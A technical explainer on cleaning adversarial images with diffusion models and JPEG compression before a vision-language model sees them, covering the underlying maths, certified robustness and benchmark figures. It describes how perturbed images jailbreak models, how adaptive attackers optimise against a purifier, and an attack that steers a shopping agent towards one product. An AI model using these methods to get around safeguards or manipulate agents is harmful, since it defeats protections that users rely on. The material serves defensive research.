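# Purifying adversarial images with diffusion models and compression before a vision-language model sees them

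## What is an adversarial image, and where does a purifier stand?

An adversarial image is a picture whose pixels someone has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model responds to it in a way the attacker chose. Researchers first studied such images as a way to fool image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. The problem is wider for vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image together with text and answer in text. An altered picture can make a VLM describe something that is not there or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

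Some defences leave the model unchanged and clean the image before the model sees it. The cleaning step, called a purifier, transforms every image, whether or not anyone has tampered with it, and is meant to remove an attacker's changes while preserving the content. Diffusion purifiers add random noise to the image and then remove it with an image-generating model. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, is an alternative that takes less computation.

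### From pixels to text

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for its red, green and blue. Language models compute with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, one list for each word or fragment of a word. A VLM therefore has to convert pixels into embeddings. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on these models, divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them.

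The encoder usually cuts the picture into small square patches, turns each patch into one embedding, and passes the embeddings through a transformer, a network in which each patch's embedding takes in information from the others. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many robustness studies attack, a 336-by-336-pixel picture becomes a 24-by-24 grid of 576 embeddings, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), so each patch is 14 pixels wide. A small connecting network then converts the results to the width of the language model's word embeddings. In the first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), this was a single trainable matrix. Qwen3-VL, a newer open family, follows the same overall plan, but it accepts pictures at their own resolution, merges each two-by-two block of image features into one embedding, and also feeds image information directly into the first three layers of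 the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how models of the LLaVA type join the image embeddings and the embeddings of the user's instruction into one sequence, which goes into the language model. The model computes each next word from that whole sequence, so the image is in effect part of the prompt, and its pixels can steer the answer in the same way that typed words do.

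An attacker can also tune the image very finely. Everything between a pixel and the probability of the next word is differentiable arithmetic, so anyone who has the model's weights can compute, for each of the 338,688 numbers in a LLaVA-1.5 input, whether raising it a little would make a chosen sentence more likely. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts in this way, because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, estimated the difference for MiniGPT-4, an open VLM in which an image takes up the space of 32 text tokens. Thirty-two words from a dictionary of 10,000 allow about 10^128 combinations, while the pixels allow about 10^362,507. When they attacked the model through text with the same objective, the search took roughly twelve times the computation and still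 worked less well. They caution that better methods for searching over words could narrow that gap.

### The attacker's problem

Write $x$ for the original image, $q$ for the accompanying text, $f$ for the model, and $\delta$ for the adversarial perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to the pixels. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta,\,q),\;y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

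Here $y$ is the output the attacker wants and $L$ is a loss, a number that shrinks as the model gives $y$ a higher probability. An attacker who only wants the model to be wrong instead minimizes the probability of the correct answer. The ℓ∞ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the budget $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change.

The standard way to solve this is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and moves each value by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker then moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the allowed range, and repeats the procedure. Because the result can depend on the starting point, the experiments in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017),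 which made PGD the usual test, started from 100,000 random points around each example. Attacks on VLMs instead use many steps, and Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 to make one image.

Papers give the budget as a fraction of 255. It limits how much each colour value can change, and all of the values may change at once.

| Budget | Share of the full range | A value of 120 may become anything from |
|---|---|---|
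| 2/255 | 0.8% | 118 to 122 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 112 to 128 |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 104 to 136 |
| 64/255 | 25.1% | 56 to 184 |

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a study of VLMs that act on web pages, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat a perturbation of 8/255 as imperceptible and one of 64/255 as perceptible. The larger one is a quarter of the pixel range, enough to turn a mid-grey dark or pale, but the subject of the picture can remain recognisable. Two annotators in the study sorted perturbed product photos into their classes at least as accurately as clean ones.

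### Jailbreaks, misreadings, and pictures with nothing to remove

A jailbreak image makes a model give harmful output that it would otherwise refuse or avoid. Qi and colleagues made theirs by setting $y$ to a list of 66 derogatory sentences and starting from a photograph of a panda. They paired the image with 40 harmful requests and judged the answers by hand. At 16/255, the share of requests for violent or criminal content that MiniGPT-4 fulfilled rose from 50.1% to 80.0%, although the 66 sentences dealt with neither. They compare the process to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task (here, misbehaviour) by optimising its input while the weights stay fixed.

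Misreading attacks make the model describe an image wrongly or give a wrong answer about it, but don't make it break a safety rule. Tiny budgets are enough. Fu and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 2/255, and its caption score on a standard photo collection (CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions) fell from 115.5 to 4.0. Its accuracy on questions about photographs fell from 74.5% to 2.9%. An attacker can also aim for one particular mistake, such as making a shopping agent pick the attacker's product.

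Misreading attacks and jailbreaks often differ in who supplies the image, which affects how far a result for one applies to the other. In a misreading attack, the victim is typically the person using the model and someone else has planted the image, so the change must be small enough not to draw attention. A jailbreak can come from the user, who attaches the image to a forbidden request and has nobody to hide it from. Qi and colleagues point out that jailbreak perturbations therefore need not be imperceptible. In some of their attacks they set no limit on the perturbation, starting from random noise and letting every pixel take any value. Success against 4/255 perturbations on ordinary photographs doesn't show that a purifier works on such images.

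Other harmful images contain no perturbation. A photograph can show something dangerous while the text asks for help with it. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reuses VLGuard, a safety training set that contains images whose content is itself harmful. FigStep, an attack that other researchers used to test VLGuard, typesets the forbidden request inside the image. Web pages can also contain planted instructions. A purifier that works perfectly will leave all of these unchanged, because it is meant to preserve what a person would see, and here that is the attack itself. A crude purifier might blur small lettering until the model cannot read it, but it would do the same to a receipt or a street sign.

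Adversarial patches fall in between. The attacker optimises a patch like any other perturbation but confines it to one area, like a sticker, where the pixels may take any value. An ℓ∞ budget does not describe such a change, so robustness at 8/255 is weak evidence of robustness to patches.

### A function in front of the model

Without a defence the model computes $f(x, q)$. With a purifier $P$ it computes $f(P(x), q)$, and nothing else in the system changes. The developer wants two things from $P$:

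$$f\big(P(x+\delta),\,q\big)\approx f(x,\,q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f\big(P(x),\,q\big)\approx f(x,\,q).$$

The left-hand condition requires the attack to stop working, and the right-hand one requires that ordinary users notice nothing. The two conflict because a transformation strong enough to destroy a perturbation tends to destroy some of the picture as well.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced a purifier called DiffPure and placed it in front of image classifiers. Much of the evidence on purifiers still comes from tests with classifiers. A classifier needs only enough of the picture to choose a label, but a VLM may have to read the small print on a package, so a purifier that is harmless to a classifier can still hurt a VLM's performance.

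Purifiers appeal to developers mostly for practical reasons. The main alternative is adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on attacked images. Fu and colleagues argue that this is expensive to maintain and generalises poorly to attacks not seen in training. Qi and colleagues add that for large language models the cost is prohibitive, that most such methods rely on a fixed list of classes whereas a VLM produces free text, and that they assume small perturbations. A purifier needs no retraining, and in principle the same one can be placed in front of any model, including one whose weights the developer cannot modify.

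A purifier's developer does not need to have seen the attack, so it is nearly right to say that purifiers make no assumption about it. But a diffusion purifier does assume, as Qi and colleagues explain, that the added noise will weaken the adversarial pattern and that the diffusion model can then restore the clean image. An attacker could exploit this assumption by building a pattern that survives the noise.

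### What the attacker knows, and what the tests count

Whether anyone will build such a pattern depends on what they know. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the purifier. This attacker solves the problem above for $f$ alone, and the finished image then meets a purifier that played no part in its design. An adaptive attacker knows the purifier too and optimises against both:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[L\big(f(P(x+\delta),\,q),\;y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

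The expectation is there because many purifiers are random and treat the same image differently each time. Attackers handle this randomness with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several runs. Some purifiers also contain steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding. For those, attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which substitutes a smooth function for the step when computing gradients. Both methods make the attack slower.

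A weaker attacker lacks the model's weights and instead optimises an image on a similar open model, hoping it will also work on the target. This sometimes works, as when an image that Qi and colleagues made on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from InstructBLIP, another open VLM, from 34.2% to 57.5%.

Papers use these labels inconsistently. Qi and colleagues call an attacker white-box if the attacker has the model's weights, while Fu and colleagues reserve the term for one who also knows the defence. A reader who misses the difference could mistake a grey-box result for an adaptive one. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of fifty papers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attribute such confusion to the separate development of research on VLM jailbreaks and research on purifiers, each with its own vocabulary and threat models. Most tests of purifiers in front of VLMs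 use grey-box attackers and misreading attacks. Among the evaluations of agents with a fixed budget that Lin and colleagues review, all but one used attacks that were not optimised against the defence under test.

Jailbreaks are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. Studies differ in who or what judges success. Wang and colleagues use text prompts chosen for their tendency to draw out toxic continuations, and count a response as a success if an automatic toxicity classifier scores it above 0.5 on any of its attributes. Models produce toxic text fairly often with such prompts whatever the image, so the rate has to be compared with a baseline measured on unperturbed images. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this baseline was 34.8% for MiniGPT-4, 50.5% for InternVL2 and 57.7% for LLaVA-1.5. Qi and colleagues measured a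 baseline of 9.2% for a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which has had more safety training.

With a perturbation of 64/255, MiniGPT-4 gave toxic output in 67.2% of cases, compared with a baseline of 34.8%. The perturbation accounts for about 32 points, and the other 35 come from the prompts and the model's own safety training. A perfect purifier would only bring the rate back to the baseline, so a rate of 35% after purification is a complete success for the purifier, even though the system as a whole is still unsafe.

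For misreading attacks, the measure is robust accuracy, which is accuracy on attacked images. Some researchers attack only images that the model originally got right, which gives a higher figure than accuracy over a whole test set. Lin and colleagues treat robust accuracy under an adaptive attack as an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack could lower it. Clean cost is the accuracy that the purifier loses on unattacked images, in percentage points. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own and 76 behind a purifier, the clean cost is 4. Robust accuracy means little without clean cost, because heavy blurring defeats many perturbations but also ruins the pictures. Lin and colleagues therefore compare a diffusion purifier only with JPEG and other simple settings whose clean cost is no higher.

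## How does diffusion purification remove a perturbation?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. To train it, developers add random noise to ordinary images in many small steps until nothing recognisable is left, and the network learns to reverse the process. A diffusion purifier adds noise to the adversarial image but stops while the subject is still visible, then uses the network to remove the noise. Because the network was trained on ordinary pictures without adversarial perturbations, it may rebuild the picture without the perturbation.

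Cleaning images with a generative model is older than diffusion models. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) moved an attacked image back towards pictures that a model of the training data rated as probable. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaced the attacked image with the closest picture that a generative adversarial network (GAN) could produce. *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) already added random noise before cleaning. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used knowledge of the defence to cut PixelDefend's accuracy on attacked images from a claimed 46% to 9%. DiffPure (2022) used existing, already trained diffusion models as its denoiser.

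### Adding the noise

In DiffPure, time runs from 0, where the image is untouched, to 1, where almost nothing but noise remains. The purifier stops at an early time $t^*$, which is the noise level. It doesn't have to simulate the steps in between, because the result has a closed form:

$$x(t)=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\;z,\qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds}.$$

Here $x_a=x+\delta$ is the attacked image, and $z$ holds one random number for each colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (Papers usually write $\epsilon$ for $z$, but here $\epsilon$ is the budget defined above.) The noise schedule $\beta$ sets how fast noise is added, and DiffPure increases it linearly by default. As $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0, the image fades and the noise grows.

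Diffusion models put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, which is two units wide, so a perturbation budget of 16/255 becomes 32/255, or about 0.13, and 64/255 becomes about 0.50. If $\beta$ rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, a common choice, its integral is $0.1t+9.95t^2$. At a noise level of $t=0.05$, the integral is about 0.030 and $\alpha$ is about 0.971. The picture then keeps 98.5% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.029}$, about 0.17, which is about 22 on the 0-to-255 scale.

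| Noise level | Picture multiplied by | Standard deviation of the noise | What is left of a 16/255 change | What is left of a 64/255 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

At a noise level of 0.05, the noise is larger than a 16/255 perturbation but only about a third the size of a 64/255 one, which it matches at a level of about 0.145. A developer who tunes the noise level on faint attacks that make the model misread an image will therefore probably set it too low for a jailbreak image perturbed by up to 64/255. An attacker who doesn't limit the perturbation's size can use an even larger one.

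Comparing sizes pixel by pixel also overstates what the noise does, because noise is independent from one value to the next, while a perturbation is a coordinated pattern across the whole image. Someone who knew both the original picture and the pattern could subtract the picture, multiply what remains by the pattern value by value, and add up the results. The noise would mostly cancel and the pattern would accumulate. For a LLaVA-1.5 input with all of its 338,688 values changed by the full 16/255, the pattern's sum would be about 400 times the standard deviation of the noise's sum, even at level 0.05. The noise therefore hides the perturbation from networks that aren't tuned to find it, but doesn't erase it. This is enough against an attacker who never planned for noise.

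### Taking the noise away

The reverse process relies on a quantity called the score. Let $p_t$ be the probability distribution of ordinary images after noising to level $t$. The score is the gradient of $\log p_t$, the direction in which a small change to the pixels makes a noisy image more probable the fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of all photographs, but a network can learn it. Developers take a clean image, add noise that they have recorded, and train the network to predict that noise from the result. Predicting the noise is equivalent to knowing the score, because of an identity known as Tweedie's formula, which *PurSAMERE* (2026), a more recent purification paper, uses in its account of score learning. With the noising above, the formula is

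$$\mathbb{E}\big[x \mid x(t)\big]=\frac{x(t)+\big(1-\alpha(t)\big)\,\nabla\log p_t\big(x(t)\big)}{\sqrt{\alpha(t)}} .$$

The left side is the average of all clean images that could have produced this noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. The right side is the noisy image, moved along the score and then scaled back up to full contrast.

DiffPure doesn't jump to this average. It goes back from $t^*$ to 0 in steps of size $\Delta=0.001$, and at each step it updates the image by

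$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\tfrac12\beta(t)\,\Delta\,\big[x+2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big]+\sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta}\;z' ,$$

where $s_\theta$ is the learned score and $z'$ is fresh random noise. The $x$ inside the bracket restores the contrast that noising took away. The score term pulls the picture towards what is probable at that noise level. A noise level of 0.15 takes 150 steps, each with its own run of the network, and the model behind the purifier sees only the final image.

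Purification removes a perturbation to the extent that ordinary pictures don't contain similar patterns. The score doesn't reinforce a pattern that ordinary pictures lack, and the fresh noise keeps overwriting what is left of it. The process also removes real details to which the network assigns low probability, and the network can fill gaps with details that were never there. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) compared the many-step route with a single run of the network, which outputs its best estimate of the clean image. With heavy noise, the single run gave blurry pictures that were mostly faithful to the original. The many-step route gave sharper pictures with invented details, and some of them showed something else. The paper argues that the first run already has all the information there is about the original, and each later step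 can only destroy some of it by adding noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also attributes the gap between the restored and the clean image to errors that build up over the steps.

The randomness in many-step purification reduces fidelity, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain the loss. Carlini and colleagues also tried a many-step method that adds no fresh noise, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. At the highest noise they tested, one classifier labelled 53.8% of the method's outputs correctly, against 35.8% after a single run. For another classifier the gap was smaller, 54.0% against 50.8%.

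Randomness in the reverse process may be worth a small loss of accuracy on clean images when someone is attacking. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, a version of DiffPure with a deterministic reverse process did slightly better than the random version on clean CIFAR-10 images (90.8% against 89.0%) but much worse under adaptive attack at 8/255 (39.9% against 70.6%). Later, stronger attacks lowered DiffPure's measured robustness, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. DiffPure's developers suspect that a fixed path from input to output is easier to attack. They also note that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so DiffPure offers no defence against corruptions of an image's colours.

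### Why the noise level has a best value

The case for adding more noise comes from a theorem about populations of images. Let $q_t$ be the distribution of attacked images after noising to level $t$, alongside $p_t$ for clean ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. For the noising process above, and for distributions that are smooth and fall off quickly, the proof gives

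$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)=-\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\int p_t(x)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\|_2^2\,dx\;\le\;0 .$$

The integral is an average of squared differences between two scores, so it can't be negative. As long as the distributions of clean and attacked images differ, adding noise brings them closer together. At a high enough noise level the two distributions are almost the same, so the denoiser starts from nearly the same distribution of noisy images whether or not the originals were attacked.

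The theorem doesn't give the gap between the two distributions at any particular noise level, which a developer would need to know. It also applies to more than attacks. If $p$ is the distribution of cat photographs and $q$ that of dog photographs, the same proof shows that they also get closer. Noise reduces every difference between images, including those the model needs to interpret them.

A second theorem limits how far the restored image $\hat x$ can end up from the original $x$. It uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which measures the total size of a change where ℓ∞ measures its largest single part. With high probability,

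$$\|\hat x-x\|_2\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2+\sigma(t^*)\,K+\gamma(t^*)\,C,\qquad \sigma(t)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha(t)}{\alpha(t)}},\quad \gamma(t)=\tfrac12\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds .$$

$K$ is close to $\sqrt{2d}$ for an image with $d$ colour values, and $C$ comes from an assumed upper limit on the length of the learned score. $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise relative to the faded picture. Both $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ are zero at level 0 and increase with the level, so the result may drift further when the purifier adds more noise.

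This bound is weaker than it may look. Its first term is the full size of the perturbation, which doesn't shrink at any noise level, so the bound is at its smallest when the purifier does nothing at all. It therefore can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original. It is also loose. The middle term alone allows an average error per colour value of about 0.25 at level 0.05 and 0.73 at level 0.15, on a scale two units wide. An error of 0.73 would wreck most photographs, yet a standard classifier still labelled about 68% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly after DiffPure had processed them at level 0.15. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.)

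The two theorems explain why a best noise level should exist, but for DiffPure it had to be found by trial. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise level rose, while accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. The main results use a level of 0.075 against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, and 0.1 against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. (One sentence of the paper swaps these two values, but its tables and explanation support this order.) The best level was 0.15 against an attack that bends the image by shifting pixels. DiffPure also used 0.15 for ImageNet photographs attacked at 4/255, and 0.4 and 0.5 for close-up portraits of celebrities attacked at 16/255.

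The portraits are an outlier. At a level of 0.5, the picture keeps 28% of its contrast under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96. The purifier could probably tolerate this much noise because its diffusion model was trained only on faces and the classifiers only had to detect a smile or a pair of glasses. Larger images also tolerate more noise before they lose the content that identifies their class, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

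Users send a VLM all kinds of pictures, so any single noise level is a compromise. Fu and colleagues object to a fixed level because some attacked images are harder to clean than others, and their purifier sets the level for each image.

### What a certificate guarantees

Nothing so far guarantees that the model's answer will be right. For classifiers there is a method that does provide a guarantee, called randomised smoothing, and it also starts by adding Gaussian noise, the bell-curve noise that diffusion models use. Take any classifier $f$. Make many copies of the image, add fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, let $f$ label every copy, and return the most common label. Suppose the winning label comes up with probability at least $p_A$ and no other label with probability above $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner stays the same for every perturbation whose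 ℓ2 norm is below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma=0.25$, a label that wins 90% of the votes against 10% has a certified radius of 0.32. If it wins 99%, the radius is 0.58.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation shifts the cloud. If the shift is small compared with the cloud's width, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how many votes can change. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and $R$ is the distance at which even that classifier's winning class would change. The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier.

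Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. They only had to find the time $t$ at which the model's noise matches the noise that smoothing calls for, which happens when $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. This is the same $\sigma$ as in the drift bound. DiffPure's first step is therefore the first step of randomised smoothing, apart from a change of scale. Work on smoothing measures pixels from 0 to 1, which halves $\sigma$, so DiffPure's level of 0.15 corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.26. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best, using one denoising run per noisy copy and without retraining any models.

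| Smoothing noise $\sigma$ | Noise level on the schedule above | Accuracy with no attack | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.145 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 13.1% |

Because of the same trade-off between noise and content, more noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but lowers accuracy at smaller ones. The classifier on its own reached 88.6% accuracy. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0% by combining diffusion purification with classifiers trained for smoothing.

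These radii are tiny compared with the perturbations used to attack VLMs. Cohen and colleagues illustrate a radius of 1.0 as a change of 255 to one pixel, or of 8 to each of 1,000 pixels. A 224-by-224 picture has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 12, or 24 times the radius of 0.5. Spread evenly, a norm of 0.5 changes each value by a third of one pixel step, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store. Even the radius of 3.0, at which Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of images, allows only a change of just under 2/255 to every value, about what it took to ruin LLaVA-1.5's captions. The model may well resist larger perturbations than the certificate covers, but the evidence for that is experimental. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone can't certify anything beyond this ℓ2 ball.

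The guarantee also applies only to the vote over many noisy copies, and DiffPure processes an image only once. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies to certify each ImageNet image. They report 1.5 seconds to denoise and classify an image, so 10,000 copies would take about four hours. Returning a label without a certificate takes far fewer copies, but the procedure abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker can cause this with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius.

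### From labels to free text

A VLM answers in free text instead of choosing a label from a list, so a vote over its answers may have no clear winner. If it describes the same street scene under 10,000 different samples of noise, it may produce thousands of different sentences, most of them correct. Each sentence then gets a tiny share of the vote, so the formula certifies nothing. *Beyond Classification* (2025) notes that Carlini and colleagues considered only classification, and tests the same noise-then-denoise pipeline on other image tasks.

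Fu and colleagues extend the smoothing argument to VLMs. They prove that above a certain noise level, the most likely label for a noised attacked image is the original one, and they give a formula for that level. The proof treats the model as a classifier that picks whichever of $K$ captions, such as "A photo of a dog", has the embedding closest to the image's. The vision encoder can work this way on its own, but the theorem doesn't cover the sentences that LLaVA writes. It also assumes that the right label for the clean image stays ahead of the others by a fixed margin at every noise level up to 1. At level 1, the schedule in the worked example leaves less than 1% of the picture's contrast, so few images could meet this condition. Restricting the assumption to the levels that a purifier uses would make it more plausible.

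A judge that classifies each answer as harmful or safe can supply the missing labels, and the smoothing certificate then applies to the majority verdict. This gives little protection against jailbreaks, because an image that produces harmful answers in 30% of noisy runs still has a safe majority, and a user who can retry will soon get a harmful answer.

A more general result, which Cohen and colleagues mention in a footnote, covers the rate itself and needs no vote. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a VLM behind a purifier gives a harmful answer to image $x$, averaged over the purifier's Gaussian noise. Then

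$$h(x+\delta)\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(h(x)\big)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This bound holds for free text, for a single pass through DiffPure and for an attacker who knows everything about the system. Suppose the harmful rate on the clean image is 1% and $\sigma$ is 0.25. For a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, which is too fine to store when spread evenly, the bound on the harmful rate is 37%. At a budget of 2/255 on a 224-by-224 picture, the norm can reach 3.0 and the bound is practically 100%, so it gives no useful guarantee at the budgets that attackers use.

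## What does JPEG compression do to a perturbation, and when does it fail?

To make files smaller, JPEG compression discards the fine detail that people notice least. Adversarial perturbations often consist largely of such detail, so saving an image as a JPEG and reopening it can disable an attack. The process is deterministic, needs no neural network, and takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor. It doesn't guarantee protection, though, and attackers who plan for JPEG compression have recovered anywhere from a small part to nearly all of the effectiveness they lost to it.

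### Blocks, waves and rounding

A JPEG encoder first separates brightness from colour. It usually stores the colour at half resolution, so that a square of four pixels shares one colour value. It then cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 from each value, and applies the discrete cosine transform to every block:

$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}.$$

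Here $f(x,y)$ are the values in the block, and $C$ is $1/\sqrt2$ at zero and 1 elsewhere. The transform produces 64 coefficients, each measuring how strongly one wave pattern is present in the block. $F(0,0)$ gives the average brightness, and large $u$ and $v$ correspond to fine texture. The transform can be undone exactly.

The loss comes from quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size $s(u,v)$ from a table and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies back:

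$$\hat F(u,v)=s(u,v)\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{s(u,v)}\right).$$

JPEG's quantization steps are small for coarse patterns and large for fine ones. A quality setting from 1 to 100 scales all the steps, and at quality 75 those in the standard brightness table range from 5 to 61.

If an attacker's perturbation adds 12 to a fine-pattern coefficient of 5 with a step of 40, the coefficient rounds to 0 both without the attack (5/40 = 0.125) and with it (17/40 = 0.425). The decoder gets 0 either way, so compression removes the perturbation along with the picture's original 5. If the same 12 is added to a coarse-pattern coefficient of 30 with a step of 6, the perturbation survives in full. The original 30 is exactly 5 steps and decodes to 30, while the altered 42 is exactly 7 steps and decodes to 42.

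The outcome depends on the quality setting. With the standard table, the same two coefficients fare as follows:

| Quality | Step for the fine pattern | What is left of the 12 | Step for the coarse pattern | What is left of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| 90 | 16 | 16 | 2 | 12 |
| 75 | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 50 | 80 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

At quality 90, JPEG enlarges the change to the fine pattern because 5 and 17 fall on different sides of a rounding boundary. JPEG therefore deletes changes that stay inside one rounding interval but can enlarge those that cross into the next.

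The transform preserves the total size of a change, so we can estimate what an attack at 8/255 can do. If the perturbation moves each value in a block up or down by 8 at random, a typical coefficient also moves by about 8. At quality 75, that is more than a whole step for a few coarse patterns but less than half a step for most fine ones, so rounding removes most of the change in the fine patterns. If the attacker instead coordinates all 64 values, a perturbation of the same size can move any one coefficient by more than 50, which no step in the table is large enough to round away reliably. JPEG therefore works best on perturbations that resemble noise. To get through, a perturbation has to be spread across coarse patterns or concentrated on a few fine ones.

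### Early defences and cheap relatives

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues proposed JPEG compression as a defence for image classifiers in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017). They also retrained the classifier on compressed images, which they called vaccination. In *SHIELD* (2018), the same group picked a compression level at random for each 8-by-8 block, so that an attacker couldn't know which quantization step would apply to each coefficient. They reported that this stopped up to 98% of grey-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers.

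Several other transformations use the same idea. Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values. Three bits per colour give eight levels about 36 apart, so rounding usually removes a change of 8, but the same change can push a value near a boundary to the next level, 36 away. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels. Adding random noise is the first half of diffusion purification, without the denoising that follows. JPEG-DL adds a JPEG layer and trains its quantization steps together with the model.

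Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, tried several of these on their attack PRAC, which is a misreading attack rather than a jailbreak. It targets a computer-use agent, a VLM that operates a web browser by looking at screenshots. The attacker is a seller who controls one product photo on a shopping page and may change it by at most 8/255. PRAC optimises the photo so that the model concentrates its attention on it, and Seip and Hein measure how often the agent picks that product out of five. With an unaltered photo, the agent picks it about a fifth of the time, which is the clean-image baseline.

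| Transformation of the image | Qwen3-VL picks the attacker's product | Kimi-VL picks it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| Darkened by 15 | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| Noise, standard deviation 2 | 83.5% | 94.9% |
| Noise, standard deviation 4 | 50.7% | 25.1% |
| Noise, standard deviation 8 | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Slight blur | 58.1% | 87.5% |
| Stronger blur | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 26.3% | 28.3% |
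| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| Unattacked photo | 19.5% | 20.2% |

JPEG at quality 75 and plain noise with a standard deviation of 8 each returned both models to roughly their baselines. That is about a third of the noise DiffPure adds at a noise level of 0.05. Against a grey-box attack like this one, noise alone may remove most of the perturbation's effect, with the diffusion model repairing the picture afterwards.

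Seip and Hein doubt that JPEG is practical, partly because at quality 75 it changed pixel values by as much as 101, more than twelve times the attacker's budget. But that is the change to the worst pixel, probably at a sharp edge such as the outline of a letter, and a purifier doesn't have to stay within the attacker's budget. Their stronger reason is that compression may harm an agent that must read small text, though they did not measure how much.

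### Other attacks that did not plan for JPEG

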